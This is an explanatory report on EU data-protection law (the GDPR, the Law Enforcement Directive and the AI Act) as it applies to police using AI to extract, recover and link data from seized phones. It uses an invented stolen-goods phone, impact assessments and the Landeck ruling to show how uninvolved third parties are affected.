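# Privacy and data protection when police use AI to recover, link and reconstruct personal data

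## Whose data an investigation collects, and which laws apply

A digital trace is a record that a device, app or network makes when somebody uses it. People create some traces on purpose, such as text messages and photographs. Many others are by-products, such as the time a phone connected to a mast, the coordinates a camera wrote into a picture, or the small preview image that stays on a phone after its owner has deleted the picture. Police and prosecutors take both kinds from the devices they seize and from companies that keep records about their customers. Often the company or its servers are abroad. The EU agencies Europol and Eurojust found that more than half of criminal investigations now involve a request for electronic evidence in another country, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns sharp rise in data requests exposes fragility of global evidence* (2026).

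Anyone who appears in such data, other than the owner of the device or account, is a third party. A few third parties matter to the case, as accomplices, victims or witnesses. The rest are uninvolved persons, who are not suspects and have no evidence to give, but whose data investigators obtain anyway. In the EU, two laws from 2016 protect all these people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the general law on personal data, and the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts.

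### From the choice of a tool to the trial

An investigation that relies on digital traces usually has seven stages. A police force chooses its software. Investigators get approval to open a phone or to demand a company's records, from a court, a prosecutor or, in some countries and for some data, a senior officer. A technician copies the data. Investigators search the copy, link what they find to other records, and keep the material, sometimes for years. If the case goes to court, prosecutors present part of the material there. The order can vary, because investigators who find a new link may need to go back for a second approval.

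Police use AI mainly to search and link data. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* describes software that collects, organises, visualises and assesses data for investigators. Such software can produce a knowledge graph, a diagram of people, places and objects and the connections between them, which changes as new data comes in. The graph may first help the detective, then shape the prosecution's file, and later reach the court as evidence. DNA analysis also began as a source of leads and became a kind of proof. According to the same article, AI systems differ from DNA analysis because they work automatically and at a scale that can affect thousands or millions of people.

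The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that grades AI systems by risk, regulates some of this software more strictly than the rest. The Commission's first draft listed crime analytics, the analysis of large datasets to investigate crime, as a high-risk use, but the final text dropped it. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* explains that a tool that only sorts data may therefore face little more than voluntary standards, while a tool that profiles people in an investigation still counts as high-risk.

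Three words describe what investigators do to get information out of a device, and the differences matter for accuracy as well as privacy.

- Extraction is copying data that is there. A technician copies a message that the owner can still see in the app.
- Recovery is restoring data that the user or the software had deleted. Many apps mark a deleted message's space as free and leave the text in place until something overwrites it, so forensic software can sometimes read it.
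- Reconstruction is producing information that no single record states. From the hours at which two phones are in the same building, a program estimates that their owners live together.

An examiner can check an extracted message against the original. A recovered message may lack its date or sender. The estimate about the two phone owners may be wrong, and it concerns something neither of them wrote down.

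### The people on one phone

In an invented example, police suspect a phone's owner of handling stolen goods and seize the phone. It holds 400 contacts, 60,000 messages and 20,000 photographs.

The contacts, at one person each, account for 400 people. If the owner also belongs to ten group chats, each with 15 members whose numbers the owner never saved, that adds 150 people. If one photograph in a hundred shows a stranger who appears nowhere else on the phone, that adds another 200. The phone then holds data about 750 people besides the owner, not counting people whom the messages only discuss, such as a friend's sick mother. If half of the messages are incoming, other people wrote 30,000 of them.

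If the 750 people turn out to include two accomplices, one victim and two witnesses, the other 745, more than 99%, are uninvolved. The guesses about chats and strangers are arbitrary, but halving both still leaves the uninvolved share above 99%.

All of these people can have rights in the data. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), the formal name of the LED, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It lists a location and an online identifier among the things that can identify someone. A face search may easily identify a stranger in the background of a holiday picture who would be hard to identify by eye. "Processing" is an equally broad term that includes collecting, consulting, combining and erasing data. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2024 Landeck judgment that even an attempt to open a phone can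 fall under the directive.

### Where the GDPR stops and the LED begins

The GDPR mostly does not apply to criminal investigations by the police. Article 2(2)(d) excludes processing by competent authorities for the purpose of preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting criminal offences or carrying out criminal penalties. A competent authority is a public body with one of those tasks, or another body to which national law has entrusted public powers for them. The exclusion applies only if both the body and the purpose qualify. A police force's payroll stays under the GDPR because paying staff is not a law-enforcement purpose, and so does a shop's inquiry into its own thefts, because the shop is not a competent authority.

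The Council of the European Union's *Data protection in law enforcement* justifies separate rules by citing the specific nature of police and judicial work and the need for data to flow freely between member states. The police directive is looser than the GDPR in places. The GDPR limits data to what is necessary for the purpose, whereas Article 4 of the directive requires only that data be "not excessive". Article 4 also omits transparency, which the GDPR lists among its basic principles.

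*Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, quotes with approval an opinion in which an Advocate General of the Court of Justice called the GDPR and the LED a "cohesive system", one general and one specific. Both laws can apply to the same record at different stages. The phone company in the invented example collects location records under the GDPR and separate telecoms privacy rules. When a prosecutor demands a week of those records, the GDPR still applies to the company's search and handover, because these are the company's own processing. Once the police hold the records, the LED applies. If the police later want to use them for something other than criminal justice, Article 9 of the LED requires authorisation in law, and the GDPR normally applies again.

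The same division applies to other private holders of data. A social-media platform is responsible under the GDPR for what it stores and discloses. So is an employer when investigators ask it for a suspect's work emails, which will include colleagues' emails. A firm that copies photographs from websites to build a face-search product decides for itself what to collect. If the GDPR applies to the firm, it covers that collection even if all the firm's customers are police.

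A software supplier that hosts or analyses case data for the police is a processor, meaning that it handles data on another's behalf. Article 22 of the directive requires a contract under which the supplier acts only on the authority's instructions and deletes or returns the data at the end. If the supplier starts to decide what the data is for, for example by using seized photographs to improve its product, Article 22(5) makes it responsible as a controller, the party that determines the purposes and means of processing. The GDPR is then more likely than the directive to govern that work, because a private supplier is not normally a competent authority.

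*Between GDPR and Law Enforcement Directive in Security Research* (Aidinlis, Barnard-Wills and colleagues, 2024) describes police forces that want to reuse case data for research but do not know whether the GDPR, the LED or neither applies. That uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to train or test an AI tool on old cases. National regulators also want a clearer line between the two laws, according to their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026). They are particularly worried about the large EU databases that serve both border control and policing. Neither law covers activities outside EU law, such as national security. When the Commission asked regulators whether they had ever queried an authority's claim to be outside the LED on such grounds, 23 said they had not.

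### The working parts of the LED

The GDPR applies directly. The LED is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law, and a person usually relies on the national version. The following articles matter most for seized and AI-processed data.

| Article | What national law must require | On the invented phone |
|---|---|---|
| 4, principles | Lawful and fair processing for stated purposes; data that is adequate, relevant, not excessive, accurate and secure; storage no longer than necessary | A stolen-goods case rarely needs all 20,000 photographs |
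| 6, kinds of people | A clear distinction, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and others | The owner, the victim and the owner's dentist get different labels |
| 7, fact and assessment | Separation, as far as possible, of facts from personal assessments | "Sent 40 messages" is a fact; "probably the buyer" is an assessment |
| 8, legal basis | Processing only where an authority's task makes it necessary and a law provides for it | Police need a basis for the analysis as well as for the copying |
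| 10, sensitive data | Processing only where strictly necessary, with safeguards | Messages to a clinic; facial measurements that software takes to identify people |
| 11, automated decisions | No seriously adverse decision by automated means alone, unless a law allows it with safeguards | A score alone should not put a contact on a watch list |
| 13, information | General information for everyone; more detail in "specific cases", which states may delay or withhold | A contact may hear nothing |
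| 27, impact assessment | A written assessment before high-risk processing | The force assesses a face-search tool before using it |
| 54, remedy | Access to a court for people who consider that unlawful processing infringed their rights | A contact can sue, if the contact finds out |

The second paragraph of Article 4 allows police to reuse data from one criminal case for another law-enforcement purpose if a law authorises the reuse and it is necessary and proportionate. Purpose limitation therefore does not by itself prevent police from using data about the 745 uninvolved people outside the stolen-goods case.

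Article 6 is the provision closest to their situation, but it is weak in two ways. The duty to distinguish applies only "where applicable and as far as possible", and the directive does not say how hard an authority must try, or by when. Recital 31 of the directive, in the copy at the Cyber Policy Portal, explains that police work inherently involves data about different categories of people. The qualifier makes sense, because on the day the phone is copied nobody knows who the 400 contacts are, and a duty to sort them all at once would force officers to read everything. The plain-language summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, omits the qualifier and so makes the duty look firmer than it is. A force with AI software that can group every face and conversation on a phone may find it harder to argue that it could not mark the obviously irrelevant ones.

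The categories are the other weakness. The article's list is open-ended but has no category for uninvolved people. It does have one for "contacts or associates" of suspects, which, read literally, puts the dentist in the same group as a courier who carried the goods. The stranger in the photograph fits none of the listed categories. *The Law Enforcement Directive*, a paper on the law's conceptual problems, finds ambiguity both in this sorting of people and in Article 7's sorting of facts from opinions. The second ambiguity matters for reconstruction because Article 7 refers to "personal assessments", which fits a detective's opinion better than a program's estimate. Treating the estimate as an assessment seems safer, because a guess recorded as fact is hard to remove from the file.

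How much the other articles achieve depends on national practice. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues studied Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, and found that none had a sufficiently detailed legal basis for police analysis of very large datasets. Bulgaria's police law, for instance, allows the police to process all necessary categories of data but does not define those categories.

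The Court of Justice has ruled that, under Article 10, an accusation alone does not make it strictly necessary to take someone's fingerprints, facial image and DNA. But France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted facial recognition on a criminal-records database as strictly necessary because officers could not compare so many images by hand. By that reasoning, the software becomes easier to justify as the police hold more images.

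German authorities regard Article 11 as irrelevant to their analysis platforms because the software only prepares decisions that humans make. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues counter with the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, in which the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's similar rule covers a score when the human decision draws strongly on it. An officer who nearly always follows the software's ranking would be relying on it in much the same way.

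Official assessments of the directive are more favourable. The Council of the European Union's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (2025) says the directive has succeeded in providing adequate protection and has improved awareness, security and transparency among police. Wahl's *Council Gives Input for Review of Data Protection Directive* (2025) reports that the Council adopted this position at the end of November 2025. The Council represents the governments whose police are bound by the directive. The five-country study also represents one side, that of campaigners, and relies mostly on research from 2023 and 2024.

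Bodies with less of a stake tend to agree with the critics about how the law works in practice, though not about its design. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), which covers all member states, reports difficulties with understanding, compliance and supervision. The EDPB values the directive highly but finds that most regulators still lack the money and staff to supervise the police. It adds that data protection officers inside police forces may have too little access to operational information to do their job well.

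### The United States, the United Kingdom and the law of evidence

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the LED. The main limit on police is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires warrants to rest on probable cause and describe what officers may search and seize. It applies mainly when the government obtains data, and does little to regulate how police sort, link or keep the data afterwards. The right is also personal, so a friend whose messages are on the phone in the example usually cannot challenge the search of it.

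The United Kingdom implemented the LED in Part 3 of its Data Protection Act 2018 while it was still an EU member state, and has kept it, with amendments, since leaving. Part 3 makes the same distinction between suspects, convicted people, victims and others, with the same qualifier, "as far as possible". According to the Council of the European Union, in late 2025 the UK was still the only country whose police data protection the Commission had formally recognised as adequate under the LED.

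Rules of evidence are separate from data-protection law everywhere. Data-protection law determines whether an authority may process data and what the person concerned can do about it, while rules of evidence determine what a court may consider when deciding whether someone is guilty. Police can obtain a genuine message unlawfully or a worthless AI estimate lawfully.

The directive largely leaves the trial to national law. Article 45 bars data-protection regulators from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity, and Article 18 lets national procedure govern people's rights over case files. Under Article 16, if police would otherwise have to erase data but must keep it as evidence, they restrict its use instead. No article requires courts to exclude evidence because of how the police obtained it. An uninvolved person could seldom ask for exclusion anyway, because they are not a party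 to the trial. The directive instead lets people complain to the regulator, sue and, under Article 56, claim compensation for damage.

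## Assessing an AI tool before it is used on cases

Few of the 745 uninvolved people whose data is on the hypothetical phone will ever learn that police have it, so their best protection may be a police force's earlier decision about whether to use a tool at all. Before using one, the force has to settle five questions, roughly in this order: whether a law allows the analysis, who is responsible for the data, how the analysis could harm the people in the data, whether to consult the data-protection regulator, and whether the tool works well enough.

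### Legal basis and responsibility

Countries differ on whether AI analysis of a seized phone needs a law of its own. *Privacy impact assessment in large-scale digital forensic investigations* (Bas Seyyar and Geradts, 2020) cites a 2018 ruling by an Amsterdam court in the Ennetcom case. The court held that investigators needed no additional legislation to use Hansken, a platform the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) built for searching seized data. In April 2026, the German federal government instead proposed explicit powers for automated data analysis.

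The Dutch approach is simpler for the police, but it puts very different tools under the same general power. A program that guesses who lives with whom intrudes more on privacy than a keyword index does. Article 8 of the LED also requires national law to specify at least the data to be processed and the purposes of the processing.

The force must also establish who the controller is, because the controller has to make the impact assessment. This can be hard. Bas Seyyar and Geradts treat the NFI, the police and the prosecution service as joint controllers for casework on Hansken, but the NFI as sole controller for software development and training courses. They add that the NFI's own processing falls under the GDPR, since the ministry it belongs to has no independent power to investigate crime. They still apply the LED, because in most member states a police unit does this work.

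### A DPIA step by step

Article 27 of the LED requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, especially if it uses new technology. The assessment must describe the processing, assess the risks, set out measures to address them, and show how the authority will comply with the directive.

Bas Seyyar and Geradts, who both worked at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, found no established method for assessing privacy impact that suited police forensics. They compared ten general methods, asking whether each was up to date, followed the GDPR, came with a software tool and gave guidance on very large datasets. They then combined the French data-protection regulator's method, the international standard ISO 29134 and the Dutch government's model, which was the only one of the ten that also took account of the EU's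 Law Enforcement Directive.

The assessment began with a description of the system, Hansken. Hansken takes in copies of seized devices, runs many forensic programs over them and indexes the results, at up to three terabytes an hour. Investigators can then search for a name, a chat message or a photograph from a particular camera. The people in the data include suspects, victims, witnesses, people whom police wrongly suspect, and third parties unconnected to the case. Hansken encrypts the data, stores the keys elsewhere and logs every request.

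The next step was to assess necessity and proportionality. An investigator may need to know whether a certain person appears anywhere in the seized material, which requires searching all of it. Nobody can say in advance which data will matter, and more complete data may also clear a suspect. Bas Seyyar and Geradts conclude that the requirement of data minimisation "cannot be met".

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports, because investigators don't have to see everything that a program may have to search. The Hansken software already limits their access to confidential messages between suspects and their lawyers. The defence supplies keywords and file names, the software marks whatever matches, and investigators cannot open a marked item unless an assessor from outside the investigation clears it. A police force could hide the clinic messages of a suspect's friend in a similar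 way. This would be harder because no lawyer supplies keywords for the friend, but an assessment could at least include proposed limits by date, app or type of file.

The third step was to identify the risks, which were unauthorised access, unwanted changes to data and loss of data. Each includes specific threats, such as reading data into the wrong case, keeping access after a case closes, linking data without permission or losing an encryption key. Unwanted changes could lead police to accuse an innocent person. Bas Seyyar and Geradts do not grade the risks by likelihood or severity, on the grounds that each police force has its own priorities and criteria.

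All three are risks to data security, and a hospital or a bank would face much the same ones. The list omits the risk that an authorised officer reads a stranger's medical messages during a lawful search, and the risk that software draws a wrong conclusion about someone from correct data. In its closing discussion, the paper concedes that uninvolved people cannot use their rights under the directive, because telling them would take disproportionate effort and could frustrate the investigation. It therefore calls for outside audits by the regulator.

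The last step produced 17 measures. Most concern security, such as removing an investigator's access on leaving a case, but several would directly help people who are not suspects:

- treating the data of suspects, victims, witnesses and third parties differently, for example with different degrees of anonymisation;
- keeping an audit trail that can show whether a search stayed within the warrant;
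- grading information by reliability, so that a rumour does not look like a fact;
- testing algorithms for bias and stating their margin of error;
- anonymising the data used for training and software tests;
- publishing a summary of the assessment.

The study remains useful as a worked example, but it was done late in the system's life. The NFI had offered this kind of central forensic service since December 2010, years before the directive existed, and the Dutch law implementing the directive took effect in January 2019. Bas Seyyar and Geradts themselves say that an assessment should come before a platform is developed. Their study was also done by insiders, and it predates software that summarises a phone's contents or answers questions about them. Such software can omit an innocent explanation or invent a detail while the underlying data stays secure and unchanged, so a DPIA written today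 needs to cover wrong output as a fourth risk.

Later guidance has moved towards checking tools throughout their use. Europol's *AI and policing* (2024) calls for regular audits and warns police that they will have to re-evaluate existing systems. On data minimisation, it points out that software can extract names and phone numbers from messages without an officer reading them. This is only a partial solution, because officers see less but the software still processes every message and produces a new list of people.

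### Consulting the regulator and testing the tool

Article 28 of the LED requires the force to consult the data-protection regulator before it starts processing if the DPIA shows a high risk that the force has not reduced, or if the type of processing is itself high-risk. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has six weeks to give written advice, and may take one month more in complex cases. It can also use its other powers, which may include banning the processing.

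The duty to consult covers processing that will form part of "a new filing system". A force that adds an AI module to a case database it has run for years could argue that it need not consult because it is creating no new system, even if the module can do far more with the same data. Interpreting the duty to cover major new functions would better protect the people concerned, but the text does not plainly require this.

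A police force should test a tool before using it on cases because the supplier's accuracy figure may be a poor guide to how well it works on seized phones. Suppose that 40 of the 20,000 photographs on the invented phone show stolen goods. Software that finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other photographs will return 38 relevant photographs and about 399 irrelevant ones, so fewer than one in eleven will be relevant. Officers will still look at far fewer photographs than they would by hand. But the force should know before it buys the software that most of the flagged photographs will be irrelevant, and it should measure the error rates on material that resembles its own cases.

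A supplier's secrecy does not excuse a police force from assessing a tool. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition by South Wales Police, the supplier had refused for commercial reasons to disclose its training data. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the refusal understandable, but held that the force still had to satisfy itself that the software was not biased by race or sex, and that it had not done so.

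### Which tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the developer of a tool (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, a guide by the Belgian law firm Timelex, sorts the high-risk police uses into biometrics, profiling and the evaluation of evidence. The rules probably apply to the invented phone as follows.

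| What the software does | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes and translates voice messages | Not high-risk | The Act does not list this use |
| Finds pictures of a stolen watch | Not high-risk | It sorts objects and does not assess people |
| Groups all pictures of the same face | High-risk, on Timelex's reading | Biometric categorisation |
| Ranks contacts by importance in a criminal network | High-risk | Profiling in an investigation |
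| Rates the reliability of a recovered message | High-risk | Evaluation of evidence |

A tool on the list can still fall outside the class if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. These exceptions never apply to software that profiles people. The provider has to claim the exception and document its reasons, so the classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the product. A police force that uses an exempt sorting tool to rank suspects may change the tool's intended purpose and take on the provider's duties.

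Some products are hard to classify as high-risk or not. Timelex gives the example of an assistant that suggests an investigator's next steps, which could in effect be evaluating the evidence collected so far. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are meant to settle such questions with practical examples, though the examples are not exhaustive.

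The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable and representative data to train and test it, build in automatic logging, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider checks its own compliance for most police tools, but biometric systems are the main exception. The police force, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

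Before first use, a public body must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. It must state how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This assessment covers the risks to uninvolved people better than a DPIA that concentrates on security. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets a force reuse the relevant parts of its DPIA. If a force copies over a DPIA like the one for Hansken, the new assessment will also overlook uninvolved people.

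### What applies in December 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from August 2028.

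Other parts of the Act already bind police. Its original bans, including the one on building face databases by untargeted scraping, have applied since February 2025. New bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, though authorities may still generate or alter abuse material where national law permits it for an investigation. The duty to train staff also applies, but it is now weaker. The original Act required organisations to ensure sufficient AI literacy, while the amended Act requires only that they take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level.

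One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards, which tell providers how to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers could hardly have shown compliance by August 2026 in the way the Act intended. But the delay leaves the people whose data these tools analyse without the added safeguards for at least 16 more months.

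Many tools will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly. Under the July regulation, selling one unit before that date also exempts later sales of the same model. A force could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and still be outside the rules. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. Software that receives frequent major updates may lose the exemption sooner, and disputes over what counts as a significant change seem likely.

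Until those dates, the main assessment that EU law requires before police start using an analysis tool is the DPIA, which the postponement did not affect.

### Suppliers, cloud hosting and training on case data

Many forces buy analysis software as a service, so copies of data from phones may sit on a company's servers. The company is then normally the force's processor. Besides the terms that Article 22 of the LED requires, the contract should specify where the company stores the data, which of its staff can open it and which subcontractors it uses. It should also cover small, easily overlooked data leaks, such as an error report that includes part of a message.

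Location matters because the LED restricts transfers outside the EU. Article 35 generally allows them only to another competent authority, and Article 39 makes narrow exceptions for individual cases. Neither article easily covers a standing arrangement with a commercial host outside the EU. Keeping the servers inside the EU avoids most of the difficulty, but it can return if support staff log in from abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a US company may also have to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. Encryption helps if the company only stores the data and the force alone holds the keys, but analysis software usually has to decrypt the data to work on it.

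A supplier may also want to train its models on real cases. One valid reason to allow this is that seized phones contain slang, damaged files and poor photographs that artificial training data may lack, and a badly trained tool makes mistakes about real people. But training is a new purpose, unrelated to the case, and it uses the messages of uninvolved people. A language model can reproduce fragments of its training text, and deleting the original file does not remove what the model learned from it.

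German ministries proposed in April 2026 to let police train AI on personal data that the state has collected using its official powers, and to pass such data to private companies for that purpose. *Rechtsstaat stärken, Grundrechte schützen* ("strengthening the rule of law, protecting fundamental rights"; von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the opposition Greens, describes the proposals. According to the motion, the training data could include material from phone taps, secretly taken pictures and undercover officers. People recorded this way had no chance to withhold anything, and many were never the target of the surveillance.

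The Greens oppose any training on such data, and their account is partisan. Others also object to the wider package of digital powers. According to the motion, the federal data-protection commissioner found the drafts incompatible with higher-ranking law, and most of the organisations consulted thought large parts of them unconstitutional or contrary to EU law.

In their motion, von Notz and colleagues instead propose developing police tools in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment that the AI Act provides for. Article 59 of the Act allows police data to be used there if it stays under the authorities' control. They also want lawmakers to wait for the results before writing a legal basis for automated analysis. The results would give lawmakers evidence about what the software can do, but tests on real case data need their own legal basis. Member states have until August 2027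 to open a sandbox.

Bas Seyyar and Geradts recommend anonymised data, which would avoid much of the conflict. It can be hard to produce, because a long chat can identify its writers even without their names. The July regulation now lets providers and deployers use sensitive data for one purpose, detecting and correcting bias, if this is strictly necessary and artificial or anonymised data would not be adequate. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access, so a force could test a face-search tool for racial bias but could not send the test photographs to the supplier.

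### Missing, late and unpublished assessments

Police have sometimes skipped the assessment. Sweden's data-protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in February 2021 after officers had used Clearview AI, a foreign commercial face-search service, without a DPIA. It also ordered the police to have the data they had sent to Clearview deleted and, where secrecy rules allowed, to tell the people concerned.

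In 2016 Police Scotland began trials of "cyber kiosks", machines that let officers look through a phone at a police station. It had not first assessed their effects on data protection and human rights. A committee of the Scottish Parliament criticised this in 2019 and found that the police had told their oversight body about the benefits of the kiosks but not the known risks. The force delayed the national rollout while it carried out the missing assessments.

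South Wales Police wrote a DPIA for its facial recognition, but in *Bridges* the court held that it was inadequate. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the assessment had not dealt properly with the resulting risks. The ruling shows that courts can examine the content of a DPIA as well as whether one exists. But the claimant in *Bridges* knew about the cameras and could read the assessment. Someone whose messages are on another person's phone usually doesn't know that police are using a tool on them and can't read the assessment for it.

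The LED does not require forces to publish their DPIAs. Police usually object that publication would reveal methods. The NFI gives the same reason for withholding some of Hansken's algorithms, although a judge may let the defence see how the software processed data in a particular case. The objection has some force, because a list of the apps that a tool cannot read would be useful to criminals.

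The risk of helping people avoid detection does not justify keeping the whole assessment secret. The published summary that Bas Seyyar and Geradts propose could state how long a force keeps strangers' photographs, whether a supplier can see them and how often the software makes mistakes. These details reveal little about how to avoid detection. The AI Act will not make them public, because police will register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and national supervisors can read.

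## Getting permission to open a phone

A police force that has assessed a tool still needs permission to use it on a particular phone. In October 2024, in a case about 85 grams of cannabis, the EU's Court of Justice set common minimum rules for that permission.

### The Landeck case

On 23 February 2021, customs officers in Innsbruck, Austria, found cannabis in a parcel addressed to a man the court papers call CG. Eleven days later, two police officers searched his home, questioned him about the sender and asked to see the connection data on his phone. He refused, so they took the phone. An expert at the district police station in Landeck and then the federal criminal police in Vienna tried to unlock it, but both failed. CG got the phone back on 20 April.

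No judge or prosecutor had authorised either attempt, and nobody had told CG about them. He found out only because an officer gave evidence when he challenged the seizure in court. The offence carried at most a year in prison, so Austrian law classed it as minor. The Austrian government disputed parts of this account, maintaining that Austrian law already required a prosecutor's order and that officers had recorded the attempts in two reports. But the Court of Justice takes the facts and the national law as the referring court describes them.

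In *CG v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), the Court first held that the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) applied, because police begin processing data when they try to access the contents of a seized phone, even if they fail for technical reasons. France, Ireland and Norway had argued that it did not apply because the police had never managed to read anything. A successful attempt gives officers everything on the phone at once, so they need to decide what they want the data for before they try.

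The Court then classed access to a phone's contents as a serious, or even particularly serious, interference with privacy and data protection. Photographs, messages, browsing history and locations can together reveal someone's habits, movements and relationships. They may also reveal sensitive data, directly or by deduction. National law may nevertheless allow access for criminal offences in general, on three conditions:

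- The law must define precisely enough the nature or categories of the offences concerned.
- Access must be proportionate in each case. The relevant factors include the sensitivity of the data, the importance of the objective, the link between the phone's owner and the offence, and the relevance of the data to establishing the facts.
- A court or an independent administrative body must review the request before any attempt at access. In a justified emergency the review may follow shortly afterwards.

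The reviewer must be able to refuse or restrict access. The Court added that the reviewer must do so if the seriousness of the offence and the needs of the investigation do not seem to justify access to sensitive data or to the content of communications. Police must also tell the people concerned why the reviewer authorised access, once telling them can no longer harm the investigation. CG already knew that the police had his phone, so they should have told him before they tried to unlock it.

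A reviewer in CG's case could have asked what the police hoped to find. If the police wanted to know who sent the parcel, a few weeks of calls and messages might have been enough.

### What the ruling does for other people on the phone

The proportionality factors mainly concern the phone's owner. In the invented stolen-goods case, the owner is clearly linked to the offence and messages to buyers are obviously relevant, so both factors favour access. None of them covers how many other people have data on the phone. The sensitivity of the data could include a friend's messages to a clinic, but the Court explains the seriousness of the intrusion mainly by what the data may reveal about one person's private life.

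One wider passage requires the reviewer to balance the needs of the investigation against the rights of "the persons whose data are concerned by the access". Read literally, that phrase includes all 745 uninvolved people on the invented phone. The Court also recalls the duty in Article 6 to distinguish between kinds of people. A judge who excluded the friend's clinic messages would therefore have good support in the ruling.

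But the ruling does not make a judge likely to think of the friend. The police request describes a suspect and an offence, nobody represents the contacts at the review, and the judge cannot know who they are before anyone has opened the phone. The judge can still predict what kinds of third-party data it will hold, because almost every phone has family photographs and group chats. The Court did not require police to say in each request how they will avoid reading such material, though this would give the wider passage some practical effect.

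Phone owners who are not suspects gain more. A suspect's flatmate, for example, has only a weak link to the offence, so police have more to justify before opening the flatmate's phone. For a suspect, the Court requires reasonable suspicion backed by objective and sufficient evidence. It gives no equivalent test for the flatmate, so the judge has to rely on how relevant the data is likely to be.

### Limits a judge could set

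The power to restrict access may be the part of the ruling that most helps uninvolved people, because it lets a judge approve only part of a search. An order for the hypothetical phone could combine several limits.

| Limit | Possible wording | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Only data from the three months around the thefts | Earlier planning, or files without a reliable date |
| Applications | Only the two apps the owner used to arrange sales | A deal that moved to another app |
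| Contacts | Only conversations with the suspected buyers | An accomplice whom police do not yet know |
| Data types | Messages and pictures of goods, but no health data | A relevant remark in an excluded file |

A date limit alone can make a large difference. If the phone's 60,000 messages and 20,000 photographs are spread evenly over five years, a three-month limit leaves 3,000 messages and 1,000 photographs. At the earlier rate of one stranger per hundred photographs, the number of strangers falls from 200 to ten. Real data would be spread less evenly, and an investigation into years of fraud would need a longer period.

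Sometimes police need only one file from a phone. In March 2025, German officers stopped a driver, and when one of them switched on a body camera, she started filming too. They seized her phone on suspicion that she had unlawfully recorded speech, and kept it for more than three months although she had offered the PIN. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2025) rejected her complaint because she had not first used another remedy, but it doubted that the long seizure was proportionate, since police could have found the video by its time and content, secured it and returned the phone.

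Narrow limits also carry a risk for suspects, since a message that clears them may be in an excluded app. A judge can reduce this risk by granting access in phases. Police first examine the material most likely to be relevant, then return with reasons if they need more. An appeal court in The Hague has mentioned this possibility, according to Ouwerkerk and Crijns (2025) in *Onderzoek aan smartphones post-Landeck* ("examining smartphones after Landeck"). They add that investigators often learn how serious an offence was only after they have read the phone, so a judge who must guess this could compensate by allowing less access at first.

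### The Netherlands: from prosecutor to judge

The Dutch Supreme Court changed its rules less than six months after the Landeck ruling. Since 2017 it had recognised three levels of intrusion. Police officers could decide on their own to look at a small amount of data. They needed a prosecutor's order for a search that was likely to give a more or less complete picture of certain aspects of the user's private life. They needed approval from an investigating judge, who oversees certain steps before trial, only for a very intrusive search.

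On 18 March 2025, in a case about phishing fraud, the court removed the middle level. Except in urgent cases, the investigating judge must now approve every search that is more than a limited intrusion. Police may still check who uses a phone or look at its most recent contacts without the judge's approval. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights summarises the decision in *Netherlands / Supreme Court / 22/03889* (FRA, 2025), but wrongly describes Landeck as requiring a possibly serious crime.

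The prosecutor's request must be specific enough about what the police will examine and how, and the judge can add restrictions. Ouwerkerk and Crijns think the request should also give as much information as possible about the offence, the grounds for suspicion and the relevance of the data. Without these details, the judge can hardly do the balancing that the Court of Justice described.

Dutch police usually unlock a phone, copy all of it and then ask the judge for permission to examine the copy. But the Court of Justice requires the review to come before any attempt at access. Ouwerkerk and Crijns find it fairly convincing that copying is already access. If they are right, Dutch police go to the judge too late. This matters to uninvolved people because the police already have a full copy of their messages by the time the judge refuses or restricts the search.

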